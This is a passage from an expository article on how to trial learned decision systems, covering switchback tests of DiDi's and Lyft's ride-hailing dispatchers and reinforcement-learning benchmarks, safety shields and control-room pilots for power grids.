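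The thresholds in the last two columns are examples. Operators should set their own before each stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on a system will find it easy to excuse a week of poor results.

### Shadow running, advice and the first days in control

In shadow running, the new system computes its decisions from live data while the incumbent stays in control. This tests everything up to sending a command. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Real matching has many complications, such as drivers who get their next rider before dropping off the current one, and an early version of the system recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases because it left some of them out. Shadow running can expose many such faults, since experienced staff can often recognise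 a bad match without anyone making it.

Shadow running cannot show how the operation reacts to the new policy's decisions. Suppose a shop's present policy keeps 60 units of a product in stock and the new one would keep 100. On the first day of shadow running, the new policy proposes 40 extra units. Nobody orders them, so the next day stock is still 40 units short of its target and it proposes 40 again. After ten days its log contains 400 extra units, although if it had been in control, it would have ordered the 40 once and then only replaced what customers bought.

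The incumbent's decisions create every situation that a shadow system meets, so the log shows what the shadow system would do first in each situation but not what would follow. Running it for a year instead of a month adds more first decisions but still doesn't show their consequences. Shadow running can fully measure a weather model's accuracy, however, because forecasts don't affect the weather.

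Advice affects the operation only when staff follow it. If they accept 80 recommendations out of 100, those are probably the ones closest to what they would have done anyway, and the results provide little evidence about the other 20. An operator can measure the effect of the advice by hiding it on a randomly chosen half of the shifts. Systems as fast as DiDi's matcher have to skip this stage, and staff can only review a sample of the system's decisions afterwards.

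Limited control is the first stage that measures what the new policy does by itself. Teams often check the results every few days and are tempted to stop as soon as the gain looks significant. If a single check has a 5% risk of a false positive, five evenly spaced checks raise the overall risk to about 14%. A team should therefore wait for the planned end before declaring success, though it can stop early if the policy is causing harm.

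### Why half the riders cannot test a new dispatcher

In an ordinary randomised trial, users are randomly assigned to get the new system or not, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups is used to measure its effect. This works if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group's outcomes. When the groups share drivers, stock or equipment, one group's treatment does affect the other's outcomes, a problem known as interference.

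Suppose a city has 100 free drivers and 120 riders in an hour, and a trial assigns 60 riders to each of two matching systems. The new system books drivers slightly faster and serves 58 riders, which leaves 42 drivers for the old one. In the trial, the new system completes 38% more trips than the old one. But after a full release, the city can still serve at most 100 riders with its 100 drivers, the same number as during the trial.

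Interference can also hide a real gain. Azagirre and colleagues expected their system to spread drivers better around a city. That would have helped riders in both groups, so the difference between the groups would have understated the system's benefit.

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives a retail example in which a promotion on some products takes sales from the others. Two ordering policies interfere with each other in a similar way if they compete for a supplier's last pallet, and two controllers cannot run the same cooling tower at different speeds at the same time. Amazon could randomise individual products in its inventory trials because an order for one product has little effect on most others.

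### Taking turns

A switchback test avoids the conflict by alternating control of the whole operation between the new and old systems. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to dairy research of the 1930s and 1940s, in which researchers fed each cow different diets in turn because milk yield varies so much between cows. The BCOOLER trials also used this design, switching systems daily.

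One drawback of the design is that it produces little independent evidence. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that such a test can have many observations but few independent assignments. With three-hour turns, a city has 112 turns in two weeks, whether it has a thousand rides or a million. A storm during one turn affects all the rides in it.

The other difficulty is carry-over, in which one system inherits the situation that the other left behind. Suppose a city completes 100 trips an hour under the old policy and would complete 110 under the new one, but takes two hours to adjust after each switch. The new policy starts with badly placed drivers, and the old one starts with well-placed drivers. If the change is steady over the two hours, the results are:

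| Length of turn | Turns in two weeks | Measured gain, all data | Measured gain without the first two hours | Hours of data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 112 | 3.3 trips | 10 trips | 112 |
| 6 hours | 56 | 6.7 trips | 10 trips | 224 |
| 12 hours | 28 | 8.3 trips | 10 trips | 280 |

When the systems alternate every three hours, the test misses two-thirds of the real gain. Excluding the transition periods corrects this but discards two-thirds of the data. Longer turns waste less data but allow fewer comparisons.

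Hu and Wager work out how much carry-over from past decisions matters when it fades exponentially. Without carry-over, the error shrinks with the square root of the test's length, so halving the error takes a test four times as long. It takes a test eight times as long if there is carry-over and no data is discarded, because the error then shrinks only with the cube root. Discarding the data from a well-chosen period after each switch nearly restores the square-root rate. If carry-over decays with a time constant of one hour, 14% of it is left after two hours and 5% after three.

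Their assumption excludes effects that build up over time. If better matching raises earnings and more people become drivers over the following months, both systems benefit equally and the test misses this benefit. A switchback also measures the effect only under the conditions of the test period. In Hu and Wager's example, a test run in December may not give the right answer for July.

Switchbacks work poorly for some operations. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over effects, high switching costs and complex interactions between regions among the reasons not to use one. If stock orders take six weeks to arrive, for example, each period of the experiment would have to last many months.

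In that case, the operator can pair warehouses with similar sales, products and past costs, toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the new policy, and compare how the two change. The choice is random because managers tend to nominate the sites with the most obvious problems, as happened with the products in the DeepStock pilot. Few companies have enough sites for precise results. With five pairs, a policy that made no difference would still do better in all five about 3% of the time, and doing better in only four would be very weak evidence that the policy works.

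### DiDi's test in five cities

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe the learned system that DiDi tested in its international markets. It keeps a table with a value for each location, which estimates the future income of a driver who is there. The matcher scores each possible pair of a driver and an order as

score = p · [a · fare + b · (γ · V(destination) − V(current location)) − c · penalty]

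where p is the probability that the trip will be completed, V is the value from the table, and the penalty covers things like a long drive to the rider. The system first rescales the fare, the change in value and the penalty to lie between 0 and 1, so that the weights a, b and c mean the same thing in every city. An ordinary matching algorithm then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score.

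This example shows the effect of V, leaving out the rescaling and the penalty and setting p and the other factors to 1. A driver is in an area worth 20 euros of future income. One order pays 10 euros and ends in an area worth 12, so it scores 10 + 12 − 20 = 2. Another pays 8 but ends in an area worth 22, so it scores 10. A matcher that used only fares would choose the first order.

DiDi compared this system with its standard short-sighted matcher for two weeks, switching between them every three hours.

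| City | Driver income | Completed requests | Accepted requests | Calls (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.977% | +0.260% | +0.087% | 4.46 |
| II | +1.255% | +0.680% | +0.530% | 6.08 |
| IV | +0.279% | +0.453% | +0.455% | 1.04 |
| V | −0.739% | −0.822% | −0.867% | 0.47 |
| VI | +0.145% | −1.102% | −0.300% | 0.19 |
| Average, weighted by calls | +1.342% | +0.422% | +0.296% | |

Driver income rose by an average of 1.342% across the five cities combined, but this figure is a poor guide to a typical city because Cities I and II account for 86% of the calls. If every city counts equally, the average gain falls to 0.58%. In the two smallest cities, riders completed fewer trips under the new system. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that where drivers and riders are sparse, there are few choices to make and the short-sighted matcher already does well.

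That explanation is plausible, but the differences between cities may be partly noise. The paper gives no margins of error. Suppose driver income, after allowing for the time of day, typically varied by 5% from one turn to the next. With 56 turns for each system, the standard error in one city would be about 0.9 percentage points. City I's gain would then be about two standard errors from zero, and City V's loss would be less than one standard error from zero. DiDi could reasonably have released the system in the large cities and run a longer test in the small ones.

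The three-hour turns raise two further doubts. A day has eight turns, so strict alternation gives each system the same hours every day, and one system might always get the morning rush. The paper does not mention reversing the order between days. It also does not mention discarding transition periods, so carry-over probably made the measured gain too small. The learned values came from a city that the old matcher ran half the time.

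DiDi's simulator had predicted income gains of 4.28% in City I and 1.36% in City II. The live system was a limited version because one component, which adjusted the minimum completion probability for a match, needed faster feedback than DiDi's infrastructure could supply. The simulated comparison also used a different baseline, a matcher that only minimised pickup distance.

### A larger estimate after the rollout

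In late December 2021, DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in one large city. The city no longer alternated between the new system and the old matcher, so Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared it with 36 other cities in the region that still used the old one. Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the other cities so that their combined trend closely matches the launch city's before the change. It then compares how much the launch city and the weighted mix change afterwards. If a measure rises from 100 to 108 in the launch city and from 100 to 102.5 in the mix, the estimated effect is 5.5 points.

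The result was a gain of about 5.3%, but this figure and the trial's 1.342% measure different things. The trial measured driver income, while the later figure is an undisclosed mixture of performance measures, with its scale removed for business reasons. The later figure also comes from a single city, shortly after a launch during the holidays, so it would include the effects of anything else that changed there at the same time.

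Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues say that alternating tests usually underestimate long-term effects, and also mention seasonal changes as a possible reason for the difference. The first explanation is consistent with carry-over between periods, but the two can't be distinguished from the published data. A useful check would be to repeat the calculation for each of the other 36 cities as if it had launched the system on the same day. If several of them also appeared to gain 5%, the estimate for the launch city would be only weak evidence that the system caused the gain there.

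### Lyft's longer turns

Lyft also puts a learned driver value into a conventional matching algorithm, and so does Uber, according to Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. Lyft's values update continuously from live trips. In Miami, for example, they rose around New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and fell back within the week.

Azagirre and colleagues used a paired design for their switchback test. In the simplified version they describe, one system is chosen at random to run a region from midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday, and the other runs the next hour. The following week, the systems swap hours, so each covers every hour of the week once every two weeks. Each region has its own random order. The analysts discarded data from just after each switch, and also from just before it, presumably because a ride requested at 9:55 may depend on what the other system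 does at 10:05.

Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the learned system took over. The system can only move drivers by giving them trips, so if downtown is short of drivers, it can send more only when riders want to go there. Lyft concluded that each alternating period had to last more than four hours, which is unusually long for the company. Four weeks contain fewer than 168 such periods per region, so the test took about a month and covered all of Lyft's cities.

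| Measure | Change under the learned system |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Requests that riders cancelled | −3% |
| Completed rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue | Over $30 million more a year |

The 13% is a relative reduction, so if no driver was previously found for 5% of requests, that share would fall to 4.35%. The revenue figure comes from Lyft's own models, which extend the test results to a full year. Lyft released the system everywhere in 2021, nearly two years after starting work on it.

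Lyft's design is the stronger of the two because it balances the hours of the week, gives the market time to settle and discards data from the transitions. However, Azagirre and colleagues report only overall figures, so readers cannot tell whether results got worse in some cities, as they appear to have done at DiDi.

### Versions that did harm

DiDi has since tested a system in Brazil that decides whether to hold back a possible match for a few seconds in case a better one appears. The system, described in *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026), uses a contextual bandit, a simpler method related to reinforcement learning that scores each choice separately. The test ran in five cities for 21 days from 21 December 2025, in alternating 30-minute periods. Completed trips rose by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50%.

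They also tried weaker versions on live traffic to find out which parts mattered. One replaced the calculated waiting times with a simple rule that held back only the least promising matches, for 30 seconds each. This version cut completed trips by 2.74% and driver income by 3.30%. The rule sounds harmless enough that a company could easily have released it everywhere without a trial.

Short turns help limit such damage, because a bad version never runs for more than half an hour at a time and the team collects comparisons quickly. They are less suitable if holding matches gradually changes where drivers are, since Lyft's market took hours to settle. Liu, Wan and Lu also describe alarms and automatic rollback, which protected both the trial and the later release. The alarms go off when the way the system grades possible matches shifts suddenly or when service gets worse. The waiting times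 are stored in a small table, which staff can read and restore to an earlier version without changing the learned model.

The next version replaced the hand-written reward with one that DiDi learned from records of completed and failed trips. In *ALIGN-HOLD*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared it with its predecessor in five Brazilian cities for 28 days, again alternating between the two every half hour. Completed trips rose by a further 0.57% overall, with gains in individual cities ranging from 0.42% to 0.83%. Because trips rose in all five cities, it is much less likely that one unusual market produced the result. DiDi has since extended the system to its whole Brazilian market.

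Even a well-run trial compares a new system only with the one in use at the time. In *GenMatch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated DiDi's 2022 learned dispatcher alongside the company's current conventional pipeline, and the 2022 dispatcher completed 0.5–0.7% fewer requests. GenMatch learns from completed trips but does not use reinforcement learning. In a 14-day live test that switched between systems every hour in three cities, it raised the completion rate by 3.86%. Simulated gains are usually too high, but in the one city with both kinds of test, GenMatch's gain was 1.17% in simulation and 5.37% live.

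### What 45 days without a failure prove

A gain of 1% shows up in every turn of a test, but a serious failure may happen once a year or less. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on any given day, and the days are independent. The chance of getting through n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves reasonably possible is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

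(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

In a three-month trial with daily alternation, the new controller runs for about 45 days. If it doesn't fail in that time, the upper bound on its daily failure rate is 6.4% from the full formula, or 6.7% from the shortcut. A controller that failed about once every 16 days on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the controller would have to run for about three years (1,095 days) without failing.

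Even this bound is weaker than it looks, because the days are not independent. Weather tends to last, and a controller that copes with one mild, dry day will probably cope with the next. If the 45 days consist of nine five-day spells, each with nearly constant conditions, the trial is closer to nine independent tests than to 45. The bound then becomes 28% per spell, meaning that up to 28% of such spells could contain a failure. Adding sites helps less than it seems to for the same reason. A hundred buildings in one region share the same heatwave, and if they run the same software, a faulty update can stop all of them on the same morning.

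The calculation also assumes that future days resemble those in the trial. A spring trial with no days above 35°C can't show whether a controller fails above that temperature, however many days it includes. Operators can create some of the missing conditions, for instance by disconnecting a sensor or cutting the network link on a quiet day with engineers present. Operators can also count near misses, such as hours spent within half a degree of a temperature limit, which are much more common than failures and give an earlier warning.

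The bound is most useful when the operator combines it with the cost of a failure. Suppose a controller saves 300 euros a day at each site, and a failure costs 10,000 euros. After 45 clean days, the expected loss from failures could still be as high as 6.5% of 10,000, or 650 euros a day, more than twice the saving. If a tested fallback limits the damage to 2,000 euros, the figure falls to 130 euros a day, and the operator can justify adding a few more sites.

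## Power networks: testing where a live failure is unacceptable

A failure on a high-voltage network can spread from line to line until a whole region loses power. No operator can run a live trial long enough to observe several such failures, so almost all the evidence about learned controllers for these networks comes from simulation and from tools whose advice staff can refuse.

### Line limits, redispatch and switching

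Control-room staff have to balance generation and demand, keep voltage within a safe range, and keep every line below its thermal limit. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, so disconnecting it is often better than letting it suffer permanent damage (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Staff cannot send power down a chosen line, because physics determines how it divides among all the available paths. When a line goes out of service, its power moves to the remaining lines and may overload them too.

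Staff can relieve a crowded line by redispatch, which means paying one generator to produce less and another, beyond the bottleneck, to produce more. Cutting a wind or solar farm's output is called curtailment. Staff can also reroute power by switching, which costs almost nothing by comparison. They can disconnect a line or rearrange a substation, where each line, generator and customer load connects to one of two metal bars. With everything on the same bar, the substation acts as a single junction. Splitting the connections between the bars makes it two junctions and sends power along different routes.

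The number of possible arrangements makes the problem difficult. A substation with seven connections has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 alternatives to the single-bar arrangement, and one with 17 connections has 65,535. Conventional optimisers struggle with so many combinations across a whole network, so staff mostly rely on arrangements they already know. Researchers hope that reinforcement learning can find useful arrangements that staff have overlooked.

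### Two lines at 70% of their limit

Networks have to meet the N-1 rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one component. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, supply a town that uses 140 MW. Each line carries 70 MW, so a policy rewarded only for avoiding present overloads receives the maximum reward. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 140 MW, so it overloads and disconnects, and the town loses power.

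The two requirements are:

present limit: flow on line l ≤ limit of line l, for every line l

N-1 limit: flow on line l after losing k ≤ limit of line l, for every line l and every component k

Meeting the second limits the lines to 100 MW between them, so a generator in the town has to supply the other 40 MW. If its power costs 50 euros per MWh more than power from the lines, the precaution costs 2,000 euros an hour. A policy whose reward includes only present overloads and money will turn that generator off, which is the omitted-cost fault described earlier.

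Ordinary testing would probably miss the mistake. If each of the two lines fails once in five years, one of them fails about once every 30 months, so there is a 97% chance that neither fails during a month-long test. Testers therefore have to simulate the loss of each component in turn. On a simulated grid with 186 lines and 62 generators, that takes 248 extra calculations for every situation. Checking every pair of lines as well would take another 17,205.

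### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French network operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to encourage research on these decisions. Entrants wrote controllers for simulated grids in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which advances in five-minute steps. The first competition used a small practice grid. Two more followed in 2020, one on whether the task was feasible and one on sustainable energy. The 2021 competition focused on trust, and those of 2022 and 2023 on future energy sources and carbon neutrality.

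Most of the solutions that van der Sar and colleagues review focus on switching, with redispatch as a secondary option. Entrants tried many learning methods, including a version of AlphaZero, which plans ahead with a model. Methods without a model were more popular because they are easier to build and tune. Many entrants also added hand-written rules, such as acting only when a line nears its limit, reconnecting lines as soon as possible, and returning to the standard arrangement once the danger has passed.

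These competitions showed that learned controllers could run simulated grids, but the results are hard to compare. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL2Grid* that entrants chose different inputs and very limited sets of actions, often without explaining why. A controller may have done well because its designer had already picked out the useful actions.

### RL2Grid: a month without a collapse

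RL2Grid turns the competition simulator into a standard set of tests. Staff of RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and the German operator 50Hertz co-wrote the paper. The set has 39 tasks, 32 on switching and seven on redispatch and curtailment, using grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. Some tasks include planned maintenance, sudden line failures or batteries. The reward combines survival, spare line capacity and cost. A run ends when generation falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated.

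The main score is the share of a month that the grid keeps running. The table shows the best result from the standard learning methods Marchesini and colleagues tried. The switching tests are the easiest versions and allow only a short list of actions, chosen in advance to keep the grid running. In the third column, hand-written rules take over whenever every line is below 95% of its limit, and they either do nothing or restore the original arrangement.

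| Grid | Switching, learner alone | Switching, with rules | Redispatch, learner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 17% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and line failures | 6% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, line failures and batteries | 7% | 28% | 25% |

On the small grid, combining rules with learning nearly solves the task. On the larger grids, even the best combination keeps the power on for only about eight days. Each method had at most 48 hours of computing time, and the versions with rules completed fewer training steps because the rules take time to calculate. The scores therefore reflect standard methods with modest computing time, and a specialised controller with more training might do much better.

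RL2Grid also has 64 versions of the switching tasks with explicit safety limits. One set forbids unmet demand and isolated areas, and the other caps the total number of overloads and the disconnections they cause. RL2Grid tested a training method that raises the penalty whenever the policy exceeds a limit. Policies trained this way failed to control even the 14-substation grid and still often broke the limits. Their overloads were worse than those of policies trained without limits, possibly because the penalties made it too hard to learn any useful behaviour.

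### MARL2Grid-TR: several learners on one grid

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides each grid among several learners because real networks have several control areas. On the 118-substation grid, 11 learners each control the switching in one area. For redispatch, an additional learner adjusts conventional generators across the whole grid, while the local learners handle batteries and curtailment. The learners share one reward, and the designers can let each one observe the whole grid or only its own area.

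The trained controllers were tested on two years of data. Each score is a share of one run, which lasts four weeks on the small grid and one week on the large one.

| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Redispatch, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Only follows rules for reconnecting lines | – | 34% |
| Several learners, MAPPO method | 79% | 58% |
| Several learners, QPLEX method | 4% | – |
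| Several learners, MASAC method | – | 25% |
| One learner controlling the whole grid | 38% | 67% |
| MAPPO with a limit on unmet demand and isolation | 19% | – |
| MAPPO with a limit on overloads | 4% | – |

QPLEX and MASAC both did worse than the table's do-nothing baseline, a controller that never acts. The single learner with either safety limit also did worse than this baseline on the small grid, at 4% and 1%. The versions with limits had promising safety scores during training, but those scores are totals over a run, so a grid that collapses on the second day can look safe because there was little time for overloads to accumulate.

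Redispatch looks much easier here than in RL2Grid, where the best score on a 118-substation grid was 25%. The set-up differs in that runs last a week instead of a month, hand-written rules reconnect lines, and the reward measures spare line capacity directly. The single learner needed about 10 million training steps to overtake MAPPO.

In RL2Grid, a rule of doing nothing while all lines were below a safety threshold raised a single learner's score to 99%. But when several learners shared the small grid under this rule, survival fell to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule left too few chances to practise moves that need coordination between areas.

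MAPPO failed at the switching task on the 118-substation grid. Helpful sequences of moves are extremely rare among tens of thousands of options, so the learners hardly ever find one. A move that relieves one area can overload a line far away, and the shared penalty comes too late to show which learner caused the overload. Some early mistakes also cannot be undone in time, because a line cannot be switched again right away.

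### What a survival score leaves out

Both benchmarks simulate random line failures but do not check every possible failure at every step. A policy can therefore run the two lines at 70 MW each for a whole month and score 100% if neither fails. Both papers name explicit N-1 checks as a needed improvement.

Grid2Op uses realistic but synthetic data on demand and generation. It calculates a steady power flow for each five-minute step and leaves out the fast changes in between. It also omits the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and of the electronics that connect solar farms and batteries. It disconnects a line after a few steps of overload, whereas real operators try to prevent the line from overheating. The simulated grids are smaller than real ones, which have hundreds or thousands of junctions. Some of these differences make the simulator harsher than reality. For example, any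 unmet demand ends the run, while real operators might cut off a small area to save the rest of the grid.

Even with a perfect simulator, operators can't tell from a controller's average survival time how often it causes blackouts. Suppose a controller survives 99% of the month on average. If its failures come halfway through the month, 2% of months end in a collapse, or about one every four years. If they come nine-tenths of the way through, 10% of months end in a collapse. The average is the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know how many collapses occurred, what caused each one and how many customers lost power.

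The reward for redispatch in MARL2Grid-TR has a similar weakness. It is

R = 1 − average of (flow / limit) over all connected lines

If ten lines are each at 40% of their limit, the reward is 0.60. If one is at 110% and the other nine are at 20%, the average loading is 29% and the reward rises to 0.71, even though the grid is about to lose a line. The learner loses future reward if the grid collapses, but the immediate reward favours the more dangerous state. Scoring the most heavily loaded line after the worst single failure would be closer to what operators need, but it would require many more calculations.

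### A shield around a learned policy

A safety shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces an action predicted to break a limit. It checks each action before it is taken, so it does not depend on how well the policy learned to avoid danger. Malik (2026) built one for Grid2Op in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. At each step, the policy proposes an action and the shield simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield replaces the action with "do nothing".

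Malik compared an ordinary learned policy with a two-level design, in which the upper level chooses a switching goal and the lower level checks and executes it. The main stress test consisted of 20 runs on a 14-substation grid, each with a forced line outage. The policies also ran on a larger grid without further training. Every run stopped after 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

| Controller | Steps survived after an outage | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run | Steps survived on the larger grid | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
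|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield without the two-level design | 158 | 114% | 23.6 | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Two-level design without a shield | – | – | – | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Two-level design with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

In the stress test, the shield tripled the survival time, and the complete system lasted to the end in all 20 runs. By the formula used earlier for clean trials, its failure rate could still reasonably be as high as 14%. The test on the larger grid does not show that the shield helps survival, because every controller lasted the full 200 steps, including the learned policy with no protection.

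The study doesn't compare the policy with a controller that always does nothing. It needs that comparison because, according to the appendix, the policy can only do nothing or disconnect one line, and such a policy can easily do worse than no policy. In MARL2Grid-TR, the controller that never acted kept a 14-substation grid running for about five days on average, so 17 hours is a short test. The low number of vetoes in the stress test could mean that the two-level policy had learned to switch lines safely, or that it rarely switched any.

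Other details make the results less credible. Malik says in one place that the larger grid has 118 buses (junctions), but elsewhere gives it 59 lines and 37 loads, which match RL2Grid's 36-substation grid. The main text describes a shield that searches for the nearest safe alternative, while the appendix describes one that does nothing. The paper still contains a note about inserting the charts. It is a useful demonstration of the idea, but too inconsistent to support a decision about a real network.

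### When the shield's model is wrong, or no action is safe

Malik's shield makes its predictions with the same simulator that runs the test, so its model of the grid is almost exactly right. On a real network, line data can be wrong. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 190 MW in total, and the shield's model treats them as identical. The shield predicts 95 MW on each and approves the action. If the first line's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) is 20% lower than in the model, that line takes 5/9 of the power, or about 106 MW, which is over its limit, and the second carries about 84 MW. A wrong record of which switches are closed could cause a much larger error.

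A wider margin would help, but it would also block useful actions. As with the cooling plants, an operator can check the margin against past prediction errors, but should do so separately for each power line. An independent measurement also helps, as with the cooling plants' sensors, because the policy and the shield may share the same faulty data.

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how wrong line data affects a learned policy. Several of them work for the grid operator ISO New England. They trained voltage controllers on models with impedance errors of 8% or 20% on one line, or up to 20% on every line, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still brought voltages back into range, usually in one step, but more energy was lost in the lines. This is encouraging for voltage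 control, but the study did not test a shield whose predictions use the wrong data.

They also used a model of New England's own network, simplified to about 3,400 lines and other branches. They trained a controller on 20 selected failures of one or two components, and it corrected the voltage in one step in all 5,000 tests with ten new failures. Those 30 failures are a small sample, whereas the N-1 rule covers the loss of any single component. Despite the title, all the tests were simulations.

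Shi and colleagues also found that one controller's reward lacked a penalty for using equipment. On a 200-bus grid, that controller adjusted an average of 16.2 transformers per case. After they added a reward for leaving equipment alone, the average fell to 10.6.

A one-step check can also approve a series of actions that leads to trouble. In Malik's tests without a forced outage, random actions that had passed through the shield kept the small grid running for only 102 steps on average. Malik says the shield may miss overloads that develop later, and suggests looking several steps ahead. The shield also doesn't check N-1. It would approve running the two lines at 70 MW each, and if one of them then failed, no safe action would remain.

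The simple rule can fail in that situation. Suppose an outage pushes a line to 120% of its limit, and the policy proposes a switch that would bring it down to 105%. The shield rejects the switch because 105% is still above the limit, and does nothing instead, which leaves the line at 120%. This may partly explain why average peak loading reached 114% in the stress test even with a shield. The shield has to simulate doing nothing, just as it simulates any other action.

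When every option breaks a limit, a better rule would choose the one with the smallest and shortest predicted overload and alert the staff at once. The correcting layers described for cooling plants also need a feasible answer. The staff then need an effective action, such as redispatching a fast generator or cutting off some customers, and enough time to take it. In MARL2Grid-TR, a line disconnects after more than three steps of overload, which leaves roughly 15 minutes. The safest course is to prevent the situation by applying the N-1 check before the outage, while cheaper actions are still available.

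### What has reached control rooms

The best-documented trial of learned control was at State Grid's Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that the company installed in its control centre in November 2019. Every five minutes, the prototype took a snapshot of a network of 45 substations and about 100 lines around the city of Zhangjiagang, then proposed voltage settings for 12 generators in five power plants. The settings were meant to keep voltages and line flows within limits while reducing the energy lost in the lines.

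Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the system received 7,249 snapshots and produced valid settings for 99.41% of them. In 1,019 snapshots some voltages were outside their limits, and the proposed settings fixed 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five. Losses fell by an average of 3.64%. Each answer took less than 20 milliseconds.

These results come from live data, but a power-flow program calculated the effects of the settings. The paper does not report that the generators carried them out, so the trial is closest to shadow running. At five-minute intervals, a success rate of 99.41% would still mean one or two invalid answers a day. The snapshots also cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in the period. If the missing ones were moments when the control centre's software could not calculate a consistent picture of the network, they may include some of the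 hardest cases. Diao and colleagues mention a pilot, then under way, in which the commands would switch real equipment in a small zone.

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports a similar installation in a provincial control centre in East China. The learned controller worked on top of the existing automatic voltage control. It corrected all the voltage violations in its test snapshots within two rounds of adjustment, and another version also cut losses by about 1%. A third version used 150 generators to keep five busy transmission routes below 90% of their limits. The control centre's software again checked the results, and the paper does not clearly show that the commands reached physical equipment. The paper also claims better performance than the existing control but gives no measured comparison.

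In Europe, the nearest tool to this work in daily use does not learn. TenneT, the Dutch network operator, gives its staff switching plans from a program called GridOptions. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it plans the next day for an area with nine controllable substations:

1. It quickly estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations throughout the day, both in normal conditions and after the loss of each component.
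2. It discards arrangements that break a limit and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
3. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the best sequence of arrangements, and repeats this with different weights on line loading and the amount of switching.
4. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 varied ones, and checks them with the same software that the control room uses.

Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. The full search takes too long for routine use, and unfamiliar plans every day would overwhelm the staff. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist of plans. The tool checks them against each day's forecast, and the team updates the list about once a month. The tool is a planner with N-1 built in, and it shows that operators can get some of the benefit of better switching without a learned policy.

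The Swiss network operator has given software more authority, and Swissgrid (2026) reports that its Optimizer Autopilot has activated control energy automatically since 2025. Control energy is power the operator buys at short notice to correct an imbalance between generation and demand. The tool predicts how much the network will need and picks the cheapest offers, and staff review the results. It began as an advisory tool that staff hardly used, partly because it took too much time. Interns came into the control centre to increase its use until automation was ready. Swissgrid calls the tool artificial intelligence but does not describe the method, so this example is not evidence for reinforcement learning. Choosing among energy offers also carries a different risk from rearranging the lines.

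| Operator | Purpose | Method | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid, Jiangsu (Diao and colleagues) | Voltage and losses | Reinforcement learning | Proposed settings from live data, checked in software |
| East China provincial centre | Voltage, losses and line flows | Reinforcement learning | Added to existing control, checked in software |
| TenneT, GridOptions (Viebahn and colleagues) | Switching plans | Search and optimisation | Advises staff |
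| Swissgrid | Activation of control energy | Not published | Acts automatically, with staff review |

NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 network operators in Europe, Asia and the United States were using partly developed tools to optimise switching. Savings of up to 100 million dollars came from basic tools that support control-room staff. In another document from its review, NESO concludes that no existing tool handles line limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. Only a handful of operators had started using machine learning for this purpose.

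Research projects are trying to close the gap. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has developed reinforcement learning controllers and tools that explain their advice. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project demonstrated its work in simulated environments, including Grid2Op. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes one of the project's two power-grid use cases, which covers the move from simulation to real operation and includes warning staff when poor data prevents the assistant from working alone. The project's open-source software, AINETUS, is at the "sandbox" stage at LF Energy, which hosts it. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project with 50Hertz and TenneT that also uses reinforcement learning to choose switching arrangements. A control-room tool is still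 a future aim of that project.

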